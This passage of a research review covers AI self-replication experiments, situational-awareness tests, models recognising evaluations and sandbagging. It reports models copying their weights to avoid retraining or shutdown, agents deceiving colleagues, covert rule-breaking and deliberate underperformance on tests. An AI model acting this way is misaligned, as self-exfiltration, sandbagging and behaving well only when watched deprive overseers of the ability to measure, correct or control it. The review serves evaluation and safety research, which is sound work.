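Palisade's results make part of this forecast plausible. Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter limit and had already copied itself from start to finish in a third of the runs it did not refuse. But it ran on a data-centre GPU, and a worm on TV boxes would need to succeed with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The forecast also assumes steady improvement, while results from successive Claude models suggest that success on a whole chain can stay low for some time and then rise abruptly.

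### Copying that nobody requested

A few experiments have tested for propensity instead, by giving agents another task and an opportunity to replicate.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Air and colleagues cite, tested agents with access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software for managing many programs at once. More than half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. However, starting more copies of a busy program is a standard way to handle a heavy workload on such a cluster, and an agent may start too many because it is overzealous about its job. Copies within the cluster also stay on the operator's own machines, where the operator can delete them.

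Pan and colleagues tested a scenario closer to the one that worries safety researchers, in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across evidence that people intended to shut it down. The researchers report that the agent sometimes decided to copy itself first so it could keep pursuing its goal. In other tests they told the agent to avoid shutdown, so those results are evidence only of ability.

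Training can also produce this behaviour. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus learned from documents that its developer planned to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

The control condition shows how much the result depended on that particular situation, which is consistent with the AI Security Institute's report of no spontaneous attempts. Some models will copy themselves without being asked if they have a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity. The experiments do not estimate how often both conditions are met in ordinary use.

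### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Security specialists have objected most often that the targets were too weak. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected much less frightening results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, similarly called the break-in in Anthropic's study trivial.

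Air and colleagues largely accept the point. Their applications lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that a company would normally have, and they stored login details where few real applications would. The researchers reply that their main contribution is what happens after the break-in, and that models' hacking ability is improving independently. This is a reasonable defence, but the Claude models almost always got in, so we can learn very little from the results about how they would do against a target that was hard to break into.

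Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that size is another obstacle, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, thinks it is infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate, because of the resources it would need. The experts see human attackers who use AI as the more immediate problem.

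Palisade's largest payload was about 119 gigabytes, which takes around 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Air and colleagues point out that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models, so they might not look suspicious there. They are much more likely to look suspicious at a company that has no reason to move such files. Smaller models produce less traffic, and households rarely monitor what their TV boxes send and receive.

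Choosing easier targets means giving up computing power. Machines with enough GPU memory for a capable model tend to be in data centres, where paid staff look after them. Household devices are numerous and poorly protected, but running one copy of a mid-sized model takes 15 TV boxes, and even then it runs slowly. Palisade tested one end of this range and Anthropic the other. In both cases the experimenters supplied suitable, reachable machines, which an agent outside the laboratory would have to find for itself.

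Bailey also disputes whether Anthropic's system should count as self-replicating, since a model split across several devices is unlike a worm or virus that copies itself whole. He accepts that self-replicating models are coming, but expects them mainly to take over work that people do now. Mirai, a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, already ran on many kinds of devices, but people had to adapt it to each new chip design, a job an AI system might automate. Bailey thinks this would change the economics of attack and defence without creating a new kind of attack, and he did not find Anthropic's demonstration of it compelling.

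Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more dismissive. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis and that the post has "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic sells AI models, and a month earlier its chief executive had warned that within a year AI could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet.

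The forecasts are more open to the charge of exaggeration than the measurements are. Anthropic described its tests as simplified and the likely spread as slow, and Palisade, which doesn't sell models, had independently found that agents can install models on machines they have broken into. The forecast is also close to what some outsiders expect. Chris Canal, who runs a company that tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have predicted summer 2027 as the time to become really worried. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, said of the scenario's likelihood that "it’s not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". She thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after recent incidents with AI agents, but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

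How long copies would survive may be the most important unknown, because neither Fudan's nor Palisade's success rates account for anyone searching for them. For example, a population on household devices that would double every three days if nobody intervened would still shrink if the average copy lasted less than about 4.3 days. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes that AI systems are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue one. For that to happen, copies would have to survive organised removal long enough to replace themselves. Kimwolf shows that malware can occupy millions of poorly protected devices, but humans operated it and the devices did not have to run a language model.

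## Tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances

The Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's experiments installed a different model, so they needed to know almost nothing about themselves. Situational awareness tests cover the self-knowledge an agent would need to copy itself, along with much that has no obvious connection to replication. Some tests consist of questions, and others are tasks that an agent can finish only by discovering facts about its own setup.

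### Knowing, inferring and acting

According to Uuk and colleagues, Laine and colleagues (2024), who built the Situational Awareness Dataset, divide situational awareness into three parts. Self-knowledge covers what the model is, its properties, its relations to other entities and its inner workings. Inference means drawing plausible conclusions about its present situation. Action means behaving in accordance with that knowledge and those conclusions.

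Suppose an agent is writing a long report and its text keeps breaking off mid-sentence. If it knows that it is a language model and that operators can limit how much such a model writes at once, it may infer that someone has set a low limit. It can then write in shorter pieces, or raise the limit if it has permission.

Success at one part doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a chatbot may name its developer correctly but notice nothing unusual about its conversation. An agent may adapt to a limit it found in a settings file without knowing who trained it.

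Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, suggest that a model might also use the limits of its own knowledge to infer facts about how people are evaluating or deploying it. For example, a model that recognised nothing in a recent newspaper could conclude that its training ended some time ago.

### Memory and general ability

The Situational Awareness Dataset includes several tasks that test what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The models that Laine and colleagues tested in 2024 are now several generations old, so those models' scores matter less than the dispute over what such scores measure.

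Critics object that a model can answer correctly from memory. The internet contains a lot of text about language models, and developers usually train a model to give its own name. Binder and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o saying "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which is true but which the model probably got from its fine-tuning data or its prompt. A model can also usually be right about itself by giving answers that are true of most chatbots. To detect this, a test needs questions on which the typical answer is wrong.

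Developers can train models to answer questions about themselves, and how much this matters depends on what evaluators want to conclude. A model trained to know its name does know its name, but a memorised answer stays the same when the facts change. A copy running on a stranger's server might still report that it runs in its developer's data centre, and this is the kind of situation where situational awareness would matter most for loss of control.

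The other explanation is general ability. Scores on the dataset correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so Uuk and colleagues ask whether the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. The correlation doesn't settle this, because even a correlation of 0.5, for instance, would leave three quarters of the variation in scores unexplained. Real self-knowledge should also improve with general ability, since drawing conclusions about one's situation takes reasoning. To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare the model with a different system that has the same information about it.

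### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. For example, a model that says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may have learned this by introspection if its training data contained no corrections of its arithmetic. With many such corrections in the data, another system could read them and reach the same conclusion.

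In one experiment, researchers asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also gave each model the original prompt separately and compared its actual answer with its prediction.

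Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on types of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same number and mix of examples, so that both models in each pair had equivalent information about the model they were predicting.

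| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other model could, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's answers stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2% accuracy.

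The trained models could also roughly predict how often their answers would have a given property, although their training examples included only the most likely answer to each prompt. For example, if a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time. On a set of animal sequences, Llama's average error in predicting its own proportions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. A different model trained to predict Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3.

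In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how it would now behave. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour should have predicted that behaviour better. Still, GPT-4o was wrong about its new behaviour almost two thirds of the time.

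Together these results are strong evidence against simple memorisation, but it is less clear whether they show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, and that these differences could give each an advantage in predicting itself. Ideally, the model being predicted would be compared with an almost identical one, but GPT-4o and Llama differ considerably.

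Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally work out its answer to the original prompt and then extract the second letter. This allows a more modest reading, in which the model needs no concept of itself. It would simply continue a sentence and read off a letter, and the phrase "suppose you were asked" would add nothing. GPT-4o would do worse at predicting Llama because it would have to override the answer it was inclined to give. This reading would also explain the experiment with Claude's answers, since a model that produces its new answer internally would predict its new behaviour.

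The failures fit this explanation. Models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the length of their response, the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. Each depends on a long piece of text, which a model probably can't produce internally before it writes its first word.

The advantage did not extend to every kind of behaviour. When the researchers tested whether the models could predict if Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. Because GPT-4o learned Llama's pattern just as well as Llama did, the result is not evidence of introspection. Self-prediction training also brought no consistent improvement on the Situational Awareness Dataset, apart from one task that closely resembled the training, so a model that can predict its own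 answers does not necessarily understand its circumstances.

Later experiments change a model's internal activity and test whether the model can tell. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Fornasiere and colleagues (2026), who report that models recognise noise applied to their activations, the numbers passing through the network. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that introspection of this sort is "content-agnostic", which suggests that a model might notice a change without being able to identify it. These experiments test access to internal states more directly than predicting a letter does, but they are even further from the practical knowledge an agent would need.

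### Describing a habit nobody named

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of self-knowledge. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and then asked the models about themselves. The models could describe the behaviour explicitly, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

This design deals with one form of the memorisation objection. The model can't have found the answer in general text about AI, because the researchers had only just trained it to have the habit. If the fine-tuning data consisted only of code, the model can't have copied the description from there either. It had to infer a general description of its behaviour from many examples.

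But the answer is still available from the training data. Another model given the insecure code could presumably predict that a system trained on it would write insecure code. That would rule out introspection as Binder and colleagues define it. They distinguish introspection from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts from its training to reach a conclusion they imply. Betley and colleagues' result seems closer to out-of-context reasoning.

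For situational awareness, the distinction may not matter much, since people also learn about themselves by noticing what they do. Uuk and colleagues raise the more serious problem that the model may be producing a learned response template without using any model of itself. For example, training on insecure code could simply make the word "insecure" more likely whenever code comes up. Self-knowledge would be the better explanation if the model attributed the habit only to itself, rather than describing every programmer's code as insecure, which would favour the template explanation.

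Self-descriptions of this kind could help developers find habits they trained into a model by accident. They would be less useful against a model with a reason to hide something, because the method depends on honest answers.

### Facts that an agent has to discover

Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach with eleven agent tasks. The agent has to reason about itself as a program running in a particular deployment, then use what it learns to reach an assigned goal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a task called Max Tokens. The agent's configuration lets it write only a few tokens at a time, but the task requires a longer output, so the agent has to notice the limit and change its own configuration.

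The agent could not learn which limit applies here by reading about AI models in general, and it would get no credit for reciting its name and developer. Uuk and colleagues say the study was specifically designed to separate self-knowledge from memorisation. The models that Phuong and colleagues tested failed these tasks, a major reason the review rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" for models up to mid-2025.

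That rating is already out of date. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven tasks. The testers gave the model 50 attempts at each task, using a scaffold that had it reason and reflect. They tested an earlier version of the model, which they expected to perform similarly. Overall, it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two tasks, "read logs" and "approved directories".

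Three months later, the model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported success rates of almost 100% on Max Tokens and two other tasks, "context size mod" and "oversight frequency". No earlier model had solved any of these three consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro performed inconsistently on the remaining tasks, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold, the point at which the company investigates whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability.

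These two results don't add up to six solved tasks, because Gemini 3 Pro may have solved some of the same tasks less reliably. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power per answer, so the mode may explain part of the improvement. Even so, going from inconsistent to near-perfect results within a single generation is a large change. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar jump on Palisade's replication test.

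Evaluators can't entirely rule out memorisation for the newer scores, because Phuong and colleagues published their tasks in 2025 and later models may have been trained on descriptions of them. An agent trained on a description of Max Tokens would have learned to look for a limit, even if it hadn't learned the exact setting. Evaluators could check for this by building new tasks with different limits in different places. A model that had learned only the published versions should do worse on them.

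General ability is harder to rule out. Max Tokens is partly a debugging exercise. The agent has to notice that a program is not working properly, find the setting responsible and change it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Pro at ordinary work of this type. It scored 68.5%, compared with 56.9%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding through a command line, and 33.5%, compared with 18.4%, on APEX-Agents, which consists of long professional tasks.

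Evaluators could isolate self-knowledge by giving an agent two versions of the task, one with the fault in its own configuration and one with the same fault in another agent's. An agent that repaired the other agent's configuration but overlooked the fault in its own would lack self-knowledge. An agent that did equally well on both might be treating itself as just another program.

For a risk assessment, it may be enough that a model can do these tasks. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". A model that does this through general engineering skill meets the definition as well as one that does it through special insight into itself. The objection that these tasks measure general ability therefore weakens the case for treating situational awareness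 as a separate trait, but a high score is just as relevant to safety. The objection also implies that scores should rise as agents get better at software work, even if nobody trains them to understand themselves.

### Awareness as a step in other tasks

Some awareness tasks are also steps in autonomous work or replication. This overlap is clearest in tasks that require a model to find and use facts in its environment, and very small in introspection tests.

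| What the model has to know or find out | Use in long autonomous work | Use in replication |
|---|---|---|
| How much it can read or write at once | Splitting a long job into manageable pieces | Configuring a copy so that it can do the same work |
| Where its own files are | Repairing its own scaffold | Copying the right weights and scaffold |
| Which folders, tools and accounts it may use | Planning work that it can complete | Working out which steps it can attempt |
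| What its logs contain | Finding out why an earlier attempt failed | Diagnosing a copy that does not respond |
| Which tasks it does badly | Asking for help or checking its work | Choosing a route that avoids its weaknesses |
| The second letter of an answer it has not given | Almost none | Almost none |

Timed task suites may partly measure a routine kind of situational awareness. For example, an agent can only read a limited amount of text at once, so its scaffold may eventually drop the record of its earliest actions. An agent that knew this would happen could save important information to a file first, while one that didn't might repeat work it had already done, which would shorten its time horizon.

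Replication requires more self-knowledge when the agent has to copy itself than when it installs another model. The Fudan researchers told their agents to replicate without explaining how, so the agents probably had to work out which files made up the model and which made up the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, which is good evidence of engineering skill but very weak evidence of self-knowledge.

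Even self-copying requires fairly little self-knowledge. An agent with access to its own machine can look up which programs are running and where their files are. It doesn't have to predict its own answers or describe its habits accurately, so low scores on introspection tests are not good evidence that a model can't replicate.

### Why awareness alone is not a danger sign

A useful assistant should know that it can't see a file the user forgot to attach, and an agent should know which folders it may change. Training a model not to know these things would make it less reliable, and probably less safe.

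Situational awareness also leaves out most of the abilities a model would need to cause serious harm. Phuong and colleagues consider how a misaligned model could cause such harm from within an organisation by sabotaging code, research or decisions. In Google DeepMind's summary of their argument, the model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. The capability level that the company tracks in its *Frontier Safety Framework* therefore requires both, and a model that passed all eleven awareness tasks would not reach it by that alone.

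The tasks also provide little evidence of what a model would do on its own initiative, because the testers assign the goal. Changing the configuration is the intended solution in Max Tokens, but in a real deployment the same change might be a sensible repair or a breach of the operator's rules, depending on whether the agent had permission. The test does not measure whether an agent would ask for permission before making the change.

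A model can also have a propensity to deceive but limited situational awareness. Outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour in real deployments, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. This argument relied partly on the model's low situational awareness scores, and it is already weaker for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which achieved near-perfect results on three of the tasks.

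## How recognising a test changes a model's results

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested affects how evaluators should read all its other results, because test results are informative only if the model behaves much as it would in ordinary use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed models' growing tendency to distinguish tests from real deployment among the main developments of the previous year, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

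A model that recognises a capability test may sandbag, which gives it a score below its real ability. In a propensity test, a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching looks safer than it is. Uuk and colleagues call this deceptive alignment when the model does it strategically. But a model might also behave better in tests without any strategy, much as people often change their behaviour because they know researchers are observing them.

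### Can models tell tests from real use?

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise an evaluation is to ask it. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, which is a concern for autonomy evaluations because they test agents.

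A model that is good at telling tests from real conversations in a balanced set of transcripts may still be unable to judge any one conversation with confidence. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests but also 20% of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, only about 0.4% of the conversations it flags are tests. A model that behaved well whenever it flagged a conversation would also behave well in a fifth of its real conversations.

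Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the idea to it, and its answer may not reflect what it recognised while it was working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead uses a model that outputs a marker when it treats its input as an evaluation. Telling this model that a scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time.

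### How often models mention a test

Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test, either in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

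That was one run, but there is some similar evidence from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned tests much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a smaller rise at the same stage, from 3.8% to 6.1%, but no clear rise in the 7-billion-parameter version.

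In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported rates for newer commercial models. Its study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The table compares its results with those of Heidari and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026).

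| Models | Test material | Responses that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models (Heidari and colleagues) | Prompts from an honesty benchmark | 0.2% to 6.1%, including ambiguous hints |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version (Souly and colleagues) | Simulated safety research | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Souly and colleagues) | Simulated safety research | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with |
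| Qwen3-32B (Zhuang and Aranguri) | Harmful requests chosen because they arouse suspicion | About a third |
| QwQ-32B and OLMo 3 32B (Feng and colleagues) | Benchmarks of harmful requests | 12.6% to 51.8% |

The rates depend so much on the test material that comparing them between studies reveals little about the models. They also depend on what evaluators can see. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the institute's scenarios, but the institute had no access to its reasoning. The institute counted any mention, however tentative, and models often went on to do the task as if it were real.

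Models' suspicions that they are being tested have already affected at least one risk assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card reporting that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model said so often that it suspected a test that the results were unreliable.

A low rate isn't very reassuring either, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for unstated recognition with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In all six models, the probe distinguished evaluation prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probe's score for a prompt barely correlated with whether the model mentioned a test (below 0.19 in every case).

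Models may recognise many more tests than they mention, or the probe may detect something else, such as the style of benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested an evaluation or real use, which makes the second explanation less likely. However, they also cite Devbunova's (2026) warning that a prompt's format can mislead such probes.

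### More realistic scenarios

To show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change how often the model recognises it and see whether the behaviour changes too. One way is to make the test more realistic. Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the users and simulates the software that the tested model uses. They thought its scenarios often looked fake, so they rebuilt the working environment to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

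They then compared simulated sessions with logs of their own staff using Claude Code. When the simulated sessions covered the same ordinary tasks as the logs, models could hardly tell them apart. The best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, models mentioned tests less often in the new environment than in the original one, but could still distinguish these scenarios from the staff logs.

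Souly and colleagues explain this by separating two causes of suspicion. Some suspicion comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns an implausible result, and better engineering can reduce it. The rest comes from the task. For example, a request to help make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself is unusual however realistic the software looks. This second kind is less of a problem than it seems, because the same request would presumably also arouse suspicion in real use, and the test would then still represent real use fairly well.

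The study didn't establish whether realism changes how models behave. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, so there was no misbehaviour for a more realistic scenario to increase. It acknowledged that a model might commit sabotage only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught.

### Changing the internal representation

Other researchers intervene inside the model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues used a model that behaved differently in tests and in deployment. When they shifted its internal activity towards deployment, it behaved more as it did there, even though the prompt still contained signs of a test.

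Such experiments are hard to interpret because the intervention may change behaviour directly as well as through the model's beliefs about its situation. Feng and colleagues tested this by finding the neurons that were most distinctively active or inactive when a model wrote that it might be in a test, then holding 5,000 of them at their usual level for other text. Mentions of tests fell to at most 1.4% of responses, whereas doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

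One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests after the change. This is weak evidence that it had been refusing partly because it suspected a test, since refusals also fell in responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway, and the loss of the written suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, although the model still rarely mentioned tests.

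Earlier steering experiments may therefore have overstated how much recognition affects behaviour. Recognition may still have some effect, because part of the remaining drop in Feng and colleagues' result could come from recognition that the model never put into words.

### Does stated suspicion matter?

Some researchers think the concern is exaggerated. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides evidence from a simulated office, where each agent helped assign staff to projects on behalf of an employee. Two of the employees had a confidential reason to avoid a colleague. When other agents asked for an explanation, 107 of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid the colleague gave a false or misleading one. Agents often mentioned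 that they might be in a test, but deception was still common.

The agents may not have thought they were doing anything wrong, though. In a related experiment, Taraz and colleagues examined 14 runs in which an agent used a calendar clash as an excuse. In 13 of them, the agent treated a true but misleading excuse as acceptable in its reasoning. A model that suspects a test has little reason to stop doing something it considers acceptable, so the result is weaker evidence about conduct that models know their developers forbid.

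The Apollo Research and OpenAI study looked at covert actions, which are closer to that kind of conduct. In a covert action, a model secretly breaks rules or withholds information. The study found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common and that unawareness made them more common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement from their safety training came from models recognising the tests.

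The kind of test a model suspects also seems to affect its results. Zhuang and Aranguri gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and sorted the responses by what the model wrote about being tested.

| What the model suspected | Share of responses | Refused the request |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
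| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

A more alarming request might make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, which would produce a pattern like this even if suspicion had no effect. But when Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same requests, the model still complied 57% of the time when it suspected a capability test and 25% of the time when it suspected a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences expressing suspicion into the model's reasoning to test for causation, but their paper contradicts itself on the direction of the effect, so that experiment is weak evidence.

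The evidence supports part of the sceptics' view. When a model writes that it suspects a test, the remark often has little effect on what it does, so the rate of such remarks is a poor measure of how far a test result is wrong. The effect also differs between models. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a study of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in which the suspicious sentence changed how often the model complied, whereas in QwQ-32B the text explained very little. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the effect is small in a new model without measuring it.

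### How recognition lowers a measured rate

Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 4% of the rest. The test will show misbehaviour in 2% of cases. In general,

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

where r is the share of tests that the model recognises and m is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise one. The next table keeps m at 4% and adds the probability that an evaluator who runs 100 independent tests sees no misbehaviour at all.

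| Tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour | Chance of a clean record in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 96% |

If a model recognises half the tests, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour only halves, which may not change a developer's decision. The distortion becomes serious when the model recognises nearly all of them, because even an unsafe model will then probably have a clean record.

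Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test only partly corrects the measured rate of misbehaviour. If the model that recognises half its tests mentions this in only half of those cases, the evaluator discards a quarter of the runs and finds misbehaviour in 2.7% of the rest, which is closer to 4% but still too low. Discarding runs may also remove the most serious temptations, because extreme scenarios tend to look the least realistic.

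The rate in real use could also be lower than 4%, because the model may sometimes mistake real work for a test. If it did so in 20% of real tasks and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in 3.2% of all real tasks.

### The evidence on sandbagging

For autonomy and replication tests, the main worry is that a model will score below its true capability. Researchers have shown that models can underperform when told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) also cites work by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which some models underperformed strategically without being told to, but in scenarios the researchers had constructed to give the models a reason to do so.

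There appears to be no public evidence of a model spontaneously sandbagging on an autonomy or replication task. In the nearest case, models recognised RepliBench's simulation, but they refused openly. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would look like ordinary failure.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on certain tests and three were honest. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models. At first it classified only one model correctly, because it missed one sandbagger and mislabelled all three honest ones. After it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

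Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That matters little to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution. They caution that their models, which they had trained to underperform, may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to. The tests also consisted of questions with clear answers, so it is unclear whether one demonstration would work as well on an agent task that takes hours.

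*Below-Chance Blindness* examines a method that psychologists use to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform mostly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores may not fall below chance. The method is also of little use for replication tests, because an agent can't set up a server by guessing, so the chance score is already close to zero and a model can't score much lower.

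A comparison of two conditions is easier to adapt to agent tasks. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes giving a model a harmless test twice, once with a note presenting it as a test for dangerous capabilities. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging. However, the comparison counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the note, so the score can also fall by chance. A model that gets each question right 80% of the time will fail about one in five of them on a second attempt, even if it isn't sandbagging. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the version without the note too. For replication, they could present the same server installation once as routine maintenance and once as a replication test.

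Repeated attempts can sometimes reveal an ability that a model hides when it recognises a test. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time when it tries, but recognises half its runs as tests and fails those on purpose. Its overall success rate is 40%. If the runs it recognises are random, its pass@10 score, the share of tasks it completes at least once in ten attempts, is over 99%. If it always recognises the same half of the tasks, its pass@10 score is about 50%.

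### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

Although an agent can fail a test on purpose, it can't succeed at a task it is unable to do. If it gets a working model running on a new server without cheating, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate in Palisade's replication experiment therefore remains valid even if the model recognised the test. Recognition could still make the result less representative of the real world, because an agent that knows it is in a test can infer that the task probably has a solution.

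Both failure and good conduct are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. When GPT-4 failed ARC's replication tasks in 2023, lack of ability was by far the most likely explanation, since agents of that period also failed at simple errands and understood little about their own situation. The same failure is weaker evidence of inability if the model can recognise tests and understands how the result will be used. Safety arguments that depend on models failing at a necessary step of replication therefore become less convincing as models improve, even if the scores stay the same. Evaluators can partly make up for this by showing exactly where the agent got stuck and that training on the task didn't help.

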